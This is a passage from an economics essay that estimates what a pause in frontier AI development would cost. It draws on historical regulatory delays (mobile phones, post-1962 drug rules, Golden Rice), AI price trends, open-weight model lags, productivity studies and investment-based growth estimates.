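Estimating the cost of a pause from Clancy's figure also requires knowing how much the pause would slow growth, which Krier does not estimate. If a one-year pause cut American growth by 0.1 percentage points and slowed medical progress in proportion, and if the lost progress was never made up, it would cost the United States about $1.2 trillion. If it cut growth by half a point, the cost would be about $6 trillion. Either figure could be several times too high if the lost progress was made up quickly. These figures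 exclude losses in other countries.

A more basic objection is that $1.2 trillion is a gross figure that counts the benefits of faster progress but not the dangers. In an earlier paper, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Clancy concluded that faster science might do net harm. His main concerns were synthetic biology, which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and AI, which is probably making that easier. Forecasters in a recent tournament also expected the risk from engineered pandemics to rise, though Clancy found their forecasts too noisy to rely on.

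Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains how delay could be a benefit instead of a cost. Ord imagines all progress happening a year earlier. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the Sun burns out, people exchange a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the distant future's, which could be much higher. But if progress itself brings the end, perhaps through a weapon that anyone can build, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year at today's quality of life without gaining one later. In that case, delaying all progress by a year would give humanity an additional year.

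Clancy's calculator compares both paths over the same 300 years, so it has a fixed end date. The delay formula has a similar bias, because it shows a loss from any wait whenever d is above zero. Ord thinks that a case for speed based only on such impatience would be troubling. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely. An AI pause would delay one technology while the rest advance, which he treats as a separate question.

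### Valuing something nobody can buy yet

Clancy's boost is hypothetical, but economists have also studied real delays. Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) estimated what Americans lost while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the courts delayed two telephone services.

A social saving compares the price of a new technology with the price of the old one, but a service has no price before it goes on sale, so Hausman first had to find one. He borrowed a solution that the economist John Hicks proposed in 1940, which treats an unavailable product as one too expensive for anyone to buy. The lowest price at which nobody would buy it is called the virtual price. A launch then works like a price cut from the virtual price to the actual one, and the consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve between the two.

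Voice mail is the simpler of Hausman's two examples. In the mid-1990s, about 16 million customers paid their local telephone company about $8 a month for it. He compared subscriptions in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, where prices ranged from $2.80 to $11, and estimated a demand elasticity of 1.61. If demand is a straight line with that elasticity at $8, it falls to zero at about $13. The customer who values voice mail most would therefore pay about $13 for a service priced at $8, a gain of $5 a month. The customer who values it least gains nothing, so the average gain is $2.50. For 16 million customers, that comes to about $480 million a year.

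But demand may not follow a straight line. If the elasticity is 1.61 at every price, a few people would pay $100 a month or even $1,000, and the surplus rises to $1.27 billion. When Hausman instead set the virtual price at $25, about what a small business would pay for a second telephone line, he got $2.1 billion. The estimates differ by a factor of more than four because they depend on different guesses about demand at prices no customer ever faced.

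The economist Ariel Pakes made this criticism in a comment published with the study. Economists usually need to know only how buyers respond to small changes around today's price, and most reasonable demand curves are similar in that range. Valuing a new product requires the whole curve, including the part with no data, so the result depends much more on the assumptions.

Pakes also pointed out that Hausman's method works only after the product has gone on sale. A regulator deciding whether to delay a service has no sales data from which to estimate a demand curve. Economists can sometimes value a product before launch by estimating what buyers will pay for particular characteristics of existing products, such as portability, and applying those values to the new one. Pakes warned that this is often difficult. For frontier AI, economists can estimate demand for the models people already use,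 but a pause would postpone models whose abilities nobody has seen yet.

### Mobile telephones, ten years late

Mobile telephones were technically ready in the early 1970s, but commercial service in the United States did not begin until late 1983, in Chicago. The FCC could not decide whether to license AT&T, which had invented the system, or its competitors, or both. Meanwhile, Scandinavia and Japan opened networks that used AT&T's technology. Hausman estimated the American delay at seven to ten years.

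By the end of 1996, 42 million Americans had mobile phones and paid an average of $49 a month. Hausman estimated an elasticity of 0.51 from prices and subscriptions in the thirty largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. The area under the demand curve is infinite at any constant elasticity of 1 or less, so he measured it only up to the price in 1985, the first year for which he had industry data, and got $49.8 billion a year. A straight-line demand curve gave $24.2 billion, which he considered a lower bound.

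Hausman then raised the lower bound to $31.2 billion because he thought the straight line implied a virtual price of only $97 a month, when service in New York already cost $125. This looks like a slip, since with a $49 bill and an elasticity of 0.51, demand on that line reaches zero about $97 above the bill, at roughly $146. Half of $97, times twelve months and 42 million subscribers, is about $24 billion, so the original $24.2 billion already allows for bills of $125 and is the better lower bound.

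Hausman estimated the cost of the delay by asking what cell phones would have been worth in 1983 if they had gone on sale ten years earlier.

| Assumption about 1983 | Consumer surplus lost in that year, $ billion (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | 49.8 |
| Price 50% higher | 33.5 |
| Price 50% higher and demand half as large | 16.7 |

He put the loss from the whole delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study by Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley had estimated $85 billion.

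Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist of the FCC, thought a price only 50% higher was far too optimistic. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, and the switches that connected calls also became much cheaper. This objection could greatly reduce the estimate. Hausman assumed in his scenarios that ten years after a 1973 launch, demand would have been at least half of what it was in 1994, about ten years after the real launch. That makes sense if phones spread because people needed time to get used to them. But if they spread because microchips became cheap, a 1973 launch would have produced an expensive phone with few users in 1983, and the delay cost much less than $16.7 billion that year.

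Rosston added that the delay had some value. The FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 would have allowed only one mobile company in each area. By the time the service began, the FCC had decided to license two, which gave customers some competition. Hausman's calculation does not include this benefit.

Pakes nevertheless found a loss of around $20 billion a year believable. He trusted a rough check more than the regressions, since it is hard to imagine that the keenest business customer valued a mobile phone at less than $100 a month. He also listed losses that Hausman had not counted, including companies' lost profits and inventions that people did not attempt because they expected regulators to delay them.

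An estimate made before the launch would have been far too low. During its breakup in the early 1980s, AT&T predicted about 1 million mobile subscribers by 1999. The actual number passed 40 million in 1996.

European governments issued their first mobile licences at different times, which provides evidence on how countries recover from delay. Gruber and Verboven's *The diffusion of mobile telecommunication services in the European Union* found that the late countries were catching up, but so slowly that they would draw level only around 2006. Their worldwide study, *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (2001), also found slow convergence, partly because of delays in issuing the first licences. Like the American counties that got electricity late, these countries could buy equipment that others had already improved, but they still needed years to close the gap. Both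 studies measure how many people had phones, and the gap in income or welfare may have closed at a different speed.

### American drugs after 1962

Telephones did little harm, so the gross cost of delaying them was close to the net cost. The difference can be large for medicines, because a regulator who delays every new drug also delays the dangerous ones.

In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for new drugs after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe. They now also had to prove that it worked, and the FDA gained more control over their tests. The economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

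Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, reports his conclusion that the new rules halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He also concluded that the rules weakened competition, which cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

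To calculate a net cost, Peltzman had to estimate the benefit of keeping bad drugs off the market. For useless drugs, he found that their share of new products had not fallen. If so, the FDA was screening out good and useless drugs in roughly equal proportion. For harmful drugs, he considered the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing, according to Reason, and still found that the rules cost more than they saved.

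The calculation is weakest on harmful drugs. To cancel a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year, the rules would have to prevent one additional disaster costing $3 billion to $4 billion every ten years. Peltzman had eight years of data from after the change, too few to show how often such disasters would otherwise have happened, and a drug that never reaches patients leaves no record of the harm it would have done. Thalidomide is ambiguous evidence for the new rules, because the FDA had refused to approve it under the old law.

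Peltzman's measure of benefits is also questionable. He valued drugs by what people were willing to pay for them, much as Hausman valued telephones. Customers soon find out whether a telephone works, but a patient who recovers after taking a useless pill may credit the pill and buy it again, so the demand curve can imply a benefit that does not exist. Reason magazine expected the FDA to attack the premise that willingness to pay measures a drug's benefit. Comparing the periods before and after the law also doesn't prove that the law caused the fall. Chemists may have already found the easier drugs, and companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide regardless of the law.

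A Cato Institute essay says policymakers responded coldly to several studies of this kind. Part of the difficulty, it notes, is that nobody knows a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and people may not share the values needed to weigh them.

The loss also depends on whether the missing drugs were delayed or never developed. By the delay formula, with d at 2%, a drug that arrives two years late loses about 4% of its value, while one that is never developed loses all of it. The same fall in the number of new drugs could therefore imply losses that differ by a factor of 25, and only the later history of each drug could show which applies.

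Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, returns to the question with newer cases. He points out that many patients waiting for an approved treatment use something else that the FDA does not regulate and that may be useless or dangerous, so the alternative during a delay can be worse than no treatment. He also finds that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits by improving health and changing the course of the economy.

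The vaccines show a limit of the delay formula, which assumes that the benefits are still available when the technology arrives. A vaccine that comes a year late does not prevent the infections of the missed year, and if the epidemic has ended by then, it may have little left to prevent. A year's delay can then destroy most of the vaccine's value instead of 2%.

### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year worldwide, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and expected varieties for farmers by 2002, but by 2012 no country had approved it. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what a ten-year delay had cost India.

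Wesseler and Zilberman used the pessimistic estimates from earlier studies of Indian public health. Each year, vitamin A deficiency killed about 71,600 children in India and took away about 2.3 million healthy life years, a measure that combines early deaths with years lived in poor health. The rice would have saved about 204,000 of those life years annually, less than a tenth of the total. They valued each life year saved at $500 and subtracted about $20 million for publicity and plant breeding.

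With introduction in 2002, the rice was worth $2.76 billion. To find the cost of a ten-year delay, they used the same formula as above, with a discount rate of 3% (2.955% in continuous time) and no adjustment for economic growth:

$2.76 billion × (1 − e^(−0.2955)) = $707 million

Wesseler and Zilberman put India's health loss over the decade to 2012 at 1.4 million life years, or 2.0 million without discounting. But farmers would have adopted the rice gradually, so part of the loss from a ten-year delay would fall after 2012.

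The $707 million figure depends almost entirely on the dollar value assigned to a life year. Wesseler and Zilberman chose a low value to avoid exaggerating the benefits. At $282,000, the value Clancy uses for Americans, the same 1.4 million life years would be worth about $400 billion. Comparing delays in dollars can therefore reflect whose lives were affected more than how many people were harmed, so comparing life years directly is safer.

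The study also contains a larger number, $1.7 billion, which is the minimum cost the Indian government must have expected from the rice to justify holding it back, though readers could easily mistake it for the damage. Introducing the rice at once would bring $2.76 billion minus this perceived cost. Waiting would keep open an even chance that the fears prove unfounded after about ten years, in which case India would get the benefits late. Wesseler and Zilberman value this chance at $1.07 billion, so waiting is the better choice only if the perceived cost is above the difference, $1.7 billion. They interpret this threshold as an indicator of the opposition's economic power. It is not an estimate of any harm the rice would do, and they cite reviews that found no evidence that genetically modified crops harm health.

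Critics replied that Golden Rice was not ready in 2002, so regulators could not have delayed it for ten years. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answered that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by 2002, and that regulation was one reason it wasn't. Because each genetic modification needs its own expensive approval, breeders worked on a single version and crossed it into local varieties, instead of testing several at once. Rules can plausibly slow research as well as sales in this way, but that does not show that regulation caused all ten years of delay. If the rice would have been ready in 2007 without the rules, the loss by 2012 falls from $707 million to about $330 million.

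The critics' second objection was that vitamin supplements, fortified food and better diets also prevent the deficiency, which had already become less common in places such as the Philippines. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives reached everyone, but they chose India because the alternatives had been available there for years and the problem remained. However, they count benefits indefinitely, so if supplements eventually reach most Indian children, the rice is worth less than $2.76 billion. The loss during the years of waiting would still be almost as large, because about three-quarters of the health benefits come from preventing child deaths and permanent damage to children's eyes, which the rice could not reverse when it finally came.

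## A cost-saving estimate for frontier AI

To value a pause in frontier AI as Fogel valued railroads, economists would need to know how much work the delayed models would have done and what that work would cost with and without them. Nobody has used the delayed models yet, so economists can only extrapolate about them. The evidence about what people would use in the meantime is much better.

### Today's models at lower prices

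Under most of the 2026 proposals, people could keep combining existing models with human labour, and those models would get cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses other data and finds a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

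A pause would interrupt part of this decline, because the price of a given score often falls when a newer model replaces an older one, as when Luna replaced o3. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier models get smarter and also get cheaper at any given level of performance.

Other causes of the decline would continue. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work. Multiplying this gain by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar suggests that even without new models, a dollar would buy roughly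 2.6 times as much AI work after a year. A task that costs $1 today would then cost about 38 cents, compared with 8 cents on the thirteenfold trend. If a pause allowed new small models, the cost would probably fall between those two figures.

Running the model is often a small part of the cost of a job, so the gap between 38 cents and 8 cents often has little effect on the total. Suppose a lawyer who charges $200 an hour takes two hours to review a contract, for a total of $400. With AI, she spends 20 minutes checking the model's work, which costs $67, and running the model costs $1. A more reliable model that halved the checking time would save $33, while making the model free would save only $1. For work like this, a pause mostly delays improvements in reliability, and nobody publishes a price series for reliability.

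### If only one country slows

Users also have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

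Other measures give longer lags. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind but far cheaper to use. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these lags understate the gap to the leading companies' unreleased models.

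Open-weight models would mainly keep prices down during a worldwide pause that left existing models in use. They would matter more if a law withdrew the best proprietary models, because users could switch to models three to seven months behind instead of working without AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. A government could ban the use of such models, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

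Suppose the United States pauses for two years while China continues. At first, users lose more each month, as they would in a worldwide pause. After about three months, Chinese models pass the best paused American ones and people can switch to them. From then on, users stay about three months behind where they would have been.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a two-year worldwide pause would forgo about 28 points, while a two-year American pause would forgo only about 3.6. If China is really a year behind, the upper end of Amodei's estimate, the American pause would forgo 14 points. The loss to users from a two-year pause by one country might therefore be between an eighth and a half of the loss from a worldwide one.

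Even the larger fraction assumes that China could maintain its current pace without an American frontier to follow. Chinese developers may rely on ideas from American research, and they have much less computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If Chinese progress slowed to half its current pace, users would fall further behind every month.

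The United States would lose more than its users would, because American AI companies would lose sales to Chinese ones. Worldwide, most of those lost profits are a transfer, like the factory that moves from one county to another. If only China slowed, Americans would lose little apart from some low-priced competition. A company that depends on Chinese open-weight models could switch to Ergo and give up about three months of progress.

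### What a year of progress adds

The Capabilities Index rose by only 6 points a year before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Its current record, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, is above even the faster trend that followed. METR measures progress with a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a one-year pause would forgo a tenfold increase, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

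Neither measure is in dollars. Fogel could compare the cost of a ton-mile by rail with one by canal because shippers paid for both, but nobody buys index points or hours of time horizon. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cloutier and colleagues add that every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed, so a single set of tests compares old and new models poorly.

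Models also do worse in ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to convert time horizons directly into savings. It is weaker evidence about the pace of improvement, which was fast inside OpenAI too. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

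### Hulten's theorem

To get from tasks to the whole economy, most economists use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a single task, it is

rise in the economy's TFP = cost saving on the task × the task's cost as a share of GDP

If bookkeeping costs 1% of GDP and software makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. The software frees accountants and offices worth 0.2% of GDP, and they produce about that much somewhere else. This step assumes efficient markets, in which the last dollar of labour or capital adds the same amount everywhere. Economists estimate the effect of a technology used in many tasks by adding up the results for each task.

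A cost-saving estimate uses nearly the same arithmetic as a social saving. One difference is that Hulten's theorem normally uses the amount people spent on the task before it got cheaper, while Fogel used the quantity they bought afterwards. For the train fare that fell from $2 to $1, the saving is $50 with the old quantity and $100 with the new one, while the true gain is about $69. If the costs are right and markets work well, the two methods give a lower and an upper limit for the direct gain. These limits are close together when the price change is small, but they can be very far apart with the price changes typical of AI.

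In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to the AI of the time. About 20% of the work Americans are paid for was exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or help with it. He expected companies to find using AI profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, which gives 4.6% of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI would save 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs, because labour is only part of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in TFP of 0.66% over the decade. Wachter and Wachter (2026) round this to 0.7% in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

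Acemoglu's calculation is now mainly useful as an example of the method. The savings came from experiments with 2023 chatbots, and the 23% came from a study of image-recognition systems. Since the result is a product, errors in the inputs multiply. If the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving were each twice as large, TFP would rise by 5.3% instead of 0.66%. He also compared AI with no AI, so even with perfect inputs his figure would be the value of the technology over ten years, not the cost of a pause.

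### Newer estimates and what people have measured

Anthropic repeated the exercise in November 2025 with 100,000 conversations between people and its model Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. On average, it estimated about 1.4 hours without AI and about 80% less with it. Applying Hulten's theorem to these savings, Anthropic estimated that they would raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. In January 2026 it lowered the estimate to roughly 1 point because Claude does not always succeed at its tasks.

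Even 1 percentage point a year would add about 10% over the decade, many times Acemoglu's 0.66%, though the two are not strictly comparable because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. But Claude was estimating its own usefulness, and it could not account for the time people spent correcting its work after the conversation ended. People also choose to use AI on the jobs where it helps most, so the average saving on other jobs of the same kind is probably smaller.

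Studies of real workers have found smaller gains or none. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, the programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though they thought it had made them faster.

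METR reported in February 2026 that programmers who returned from its first study were about 18% faster with newer AI tools, although the margin of error was wide enough to include zero. Many had declined to submit tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too low. It also shows that work without AI is getting harder to measure. The success of a new technology leaves historians less evidence about the old one, a problem Fogel also faced with canals that had lost their customers to railroads.

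Savings on single tasks have been slow to appear across whole companies. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and linked their answers to official records. They found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, with no significant effect on their earnings or hours. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, but the executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three.

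Nearly all of this research compares people who have AI with people who don't. The cost of a pause depends on a narrower comparison, between people who have the next model and people who have the current one. Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025) comes closest to measuring this. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 older and newer models. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. The gain was smaller when the task required the model to use other software, as agents do. Models have since become much better agents, so a similar experiment in late 2026 might give a larger figure.

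Consumers benefit as well, mostly in ways that GDP leaves out. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Users wanted $98 on average. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the figure at $172 billion by early 2026.

These surveys cover the loss of every generative AI tool, so they measure the value of the technology rather than the cost of a delay. The $75 billion increase does not isolate the value of better models, because it also reflects growth in the number of users, which would continue during a pause. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to have next year's model now, but few could give a meaningful answer, just as few people in 1973 could have said what a mobile phone was worth to them.

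### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how the choices matter. An economy produces $30 trillion a year. The next generation of AI models would affect tasks that would cost $1.5 trillion, or 5% of GDP, if people did them without AI. Existing models can cut that cost by 60%, to $600 billion, and the next models could cut it by 80%, to $300 billion.

| What the estimate compares | Saving, $ billion a year | Share of GDP, % |
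|---|---|---|
| Next models with human labour alone | 1,200 | 4.0 |
| Next models with existing models | 300 | 1.0 |
| Next models with existing models, used for 30% of the work | 90 | 0.3 |

The $1.2 trillion saving is relative to having no AI, but people would keep three-quarters of it during a pause by using existing models. It resembles Fogel's estimate for a country with only wagons. Compared with existing models, the next ones would save only an extra 20% of the original bill, or $300 billion. If companies use them for 30% of the work in the first year, a one-year delay costs $90 billion, provided the economy then catches up completely. If the economy instead stayed a year behind forever and lost $90 billion annually, the total would be $4.5 trillion at the 2% net discount rate used earlier.

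All these amounts are proportional to the 5% of GDP, which is a guess. The $300 billion also depends on how much better the next models are. In the example, they halve the remaining bill of $600 billion. If they reduced it by 8%, Merali's figure for a year of progress, the saving would be $48 billion with full adoption.

Human labour can be the right comparator, however, for tasks that existing models cannot do at all. Suppose a quarter of the $1.5 trillion is work of this kind, such as running a long engineering project without supervision. The next models save 80% of that quarter, or $300 billion, and 20% of the rest, or $225 billion. With full adoption, the total saving rises from $300 billion to $525 billion. The comparator therefore has to be chosen task by task, and the estimate depends heavily on how much of the next models' work would be new, which is the hardest quantity to know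 before the models exist.

### Do organisations set the pace?

The 30% in the example may be too high or too low. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But even if AI finds new drugs faster, for example, the drugs still need clinical trials that take years, and speeding up the trials requires institutional change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption in safety-critical work lags by decades.

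They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Those agents used models from earlier in 2026, so the result may not last, but much ordinary office work is also hard to check.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a short pause in frontier AI costs less than one would expect from the models' progress. A hospital that takes three years to approve any AI system loses nothing this year if a better model arrives late. Companies could also use the pause to work through their backlog of uses for existing models. The evidence from Denmark and the executives fits this view, since most companies had AI for some time before it changed much.

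A pause still has a cost when adoption is slow, because companies that adopt late usually buy the newest version, not the one on sale when they began to plan. A factory that switched to electricity in 1925 installed 1925 motors, which would have been worse if motors had stopped improving in 1915. Similarly, a hospital that finishes its approvals in 2029 would get a worse system if a pause had left models permanently behind where they would otherwise have been. Slow adoption therefore reduces the cost of a pause most when models catch up before most users adopt them.

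The argument also depends on what holds organisations back. Some wait because their staff must learn new routines, which they could do with today's models. Others wait because today's models make too many mistakes. These organisations need more capable models, so a pause would make them wait longer, even though the delay appears to be internal.

One reply is that agents may spread much faster than electric motors did, because a company can use them on computers it already owns, without rebuilding a factory, and can replace an old model with a better one overnight. Roodman and Bye also calculate that the price of AI is falling 54 times faster than the price of electricity did in the century to 1973, which implies that electricity got about 5% cheaper a year.

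*The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. It also gives an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, although electricity and the internet took decades. Very capable agents might do some of the reorganising themselves, by rewriting a company's software or training its staff.

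Widespread use is weak evidence of productivity. Companies whose employees draft emails with AI every day may be at the same stage as the first electric factories, which kept their old shafts and belts and gained little until they reorganised. AI agents could speed up that reorganisation in software companies, where the work is already on computers and tests can check much of it. It is harder to see how they would shorten a five-year study of whether a drug prevents heart attacks. A pause would therefore probably cost software companies a good deal in its first year and hospitals very little, a difference hidden by a single adoption rate for the whole economy.

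Faster adoption raises the cost of a delay because more people would have used the next model soon after its release. But existing models also spread faster, so people have a better alternative during the pause. In the illustration, raising the next models' share of the work from 30% to 60% doubles the cost of a one-year delay to $180 billion. The doubling holds only if the same users would otherwise have had existing models. The next model is worth four times as much to users who would otherwise have had no AI, but they can still adopt an existing model during a pause.

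### Errors in both directions

The table lists the main mistakes in a cost-saving estimate for AI and the direction in which each one changes the result.

| Choice or omission | Effect on the estimated cost of a pause |
|---|---|
| Comparing the next models with unaided people on tasks that existing models can do | Too high |
| Assuming that everyone adopts the next models at once | Too high |
| Treating test scores as success in real work | Too high |
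| Using the quantity of AI work that people buy at the new, lower price | Too high |
| Counting prices that are below cost as savings | Too high |
| Comparing with today's models at today's prices | Too high |
| Using savings measured with models from 2023 to 2025 | Probably too low |
| Leaving out unpaid uses, such as help with homework or health questions | Too low |
| Assuming efficient markets when markups or scarce credit hold production back | Probably too low |
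| Leaving out AI that speeds up research, including research on AI | Too low |
| Counting only the tasks that people do now | Too low |

If the price falls by a factor of 725, roughly the fall from o3 to Luna, and the elasticity of demand is 1, the error from quantities makes the social saving more than a hundred times the gain to buyers.

Prices can also mislead because investors have covered large losses at AI companies. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that the price decline would look much flatter if it included those losses. McClelland's objection to Fogel was similar, but concerned monopoly profits rather than investors' losses. Roodman and Bye call their numbers reasonably representative but not exact. Such a subsidy could hardly explain a 725-fold fall in price, but it could matter a good deal for the smaller differences between successive frontier models.

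The last row of the table is the hardest to correct. The next models might let a small clinic run its own drug trials or a village school give every child a private Latin tutor. Nobody pays for those things now because they would cost too much, so they add almost nothing to a total based on current spending. Hausman had 42 million mobile phone users to study, but for a model that does not exist yet, whoever makes the estimate has to guess both what it can do and how much anyone would want it.

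## Investment, share prices and growth models

Investors also have to guess what future AI models will be worth when they decide how much to invest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on data centres and other capital in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. By June 2026, forecasts for that year came to about $755 billion. Economists can estimate the returns that would justify this spending. They can also project AI's effects using growth models that describe how it might speed up research. Unlike Fogel's method, both approaches can be used before the technology has spread through the economy.

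### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies keep buying equipment until the discounted future earnings from the last dollar of equipment just cover its cost. In their model, investors require a return of 15% a year, and a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The last $100 of equipment therefore has to bring in $40 a year.

Each extra data centre earns less than the one before. If the companies suddenly want many more, they must expect data centres in general to earn more than before. Wachter and Wachter attribute the change to a jump in the AI sector's productivity. If productivity rises m-fold, the companies want m times as much equipment.

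In 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out, so they must have owned about $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion, of equipment. After the jump, they expand to m times that amount and keep replacing a quarter of what they own every year. Their actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, so

620 × (m − 1) + 620 × 0.25 + 3 × 620 × 0.25 × m = 2,452

The first term is the expansion, and the others are four years of replacement. The solution is m = 2.7. Almost half of the $2,452 billion is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, which they pieced together because no company had published a forecast. But if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would still be about 2.4.

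The 2.7-fold jump applies to the AI sector, which previously produced about 3% of GDP. If nothing else changes, GDP rises by about 5%. Jessica Wachter compared this to the information technology boom of the 1990s in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026).

The paper's larger numbers come from Wachter and Wachter's added assumption that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. The table shows the results. Its last column gives a rough cost of delay, assuming that a pause postpones the further jumps by exactly one year and that the economy then reaches the same level as it would have without the pause.

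| Further jumps | Probability, % | GDP gain from AI by 2030, % | Cost of a one-year delay, % of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| One | 50 | 20 | 14 |
| Two | 25 | 58 | 53 |

The cost is zero in the first row because the jump behind the 5% has already happened, and people would keep existing models during the pause. The probability-weighted cost of the delay is about 20% of a year's GDP, or $6 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. This figure measures lost output rather than lost welfare, since nearly a fifth of the extra output from one further jump would go to replacing worn-out equipment.

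The $6 trillion figure also depends almost entirely on the two 50% probabilities, which together imply a 75% chance that the AI sector's productivity will nearly triple again by 2030. Jessica Wachter explained that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the most uncertain thing possible, but a 75% chance is a bold forecast, and the spending data support only the first jump.

### If the investors are wrong

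Managers believe in the first jump, but they could be wrong even about that. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. If customers turn out not to want much more AI, the companies will lose money on their data centres, cut their spending and perhaps default on their debts. The predicted GDP gain would shrink too, because it consists of the AI sector's own output. Wachter and Wachter write that the result would be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

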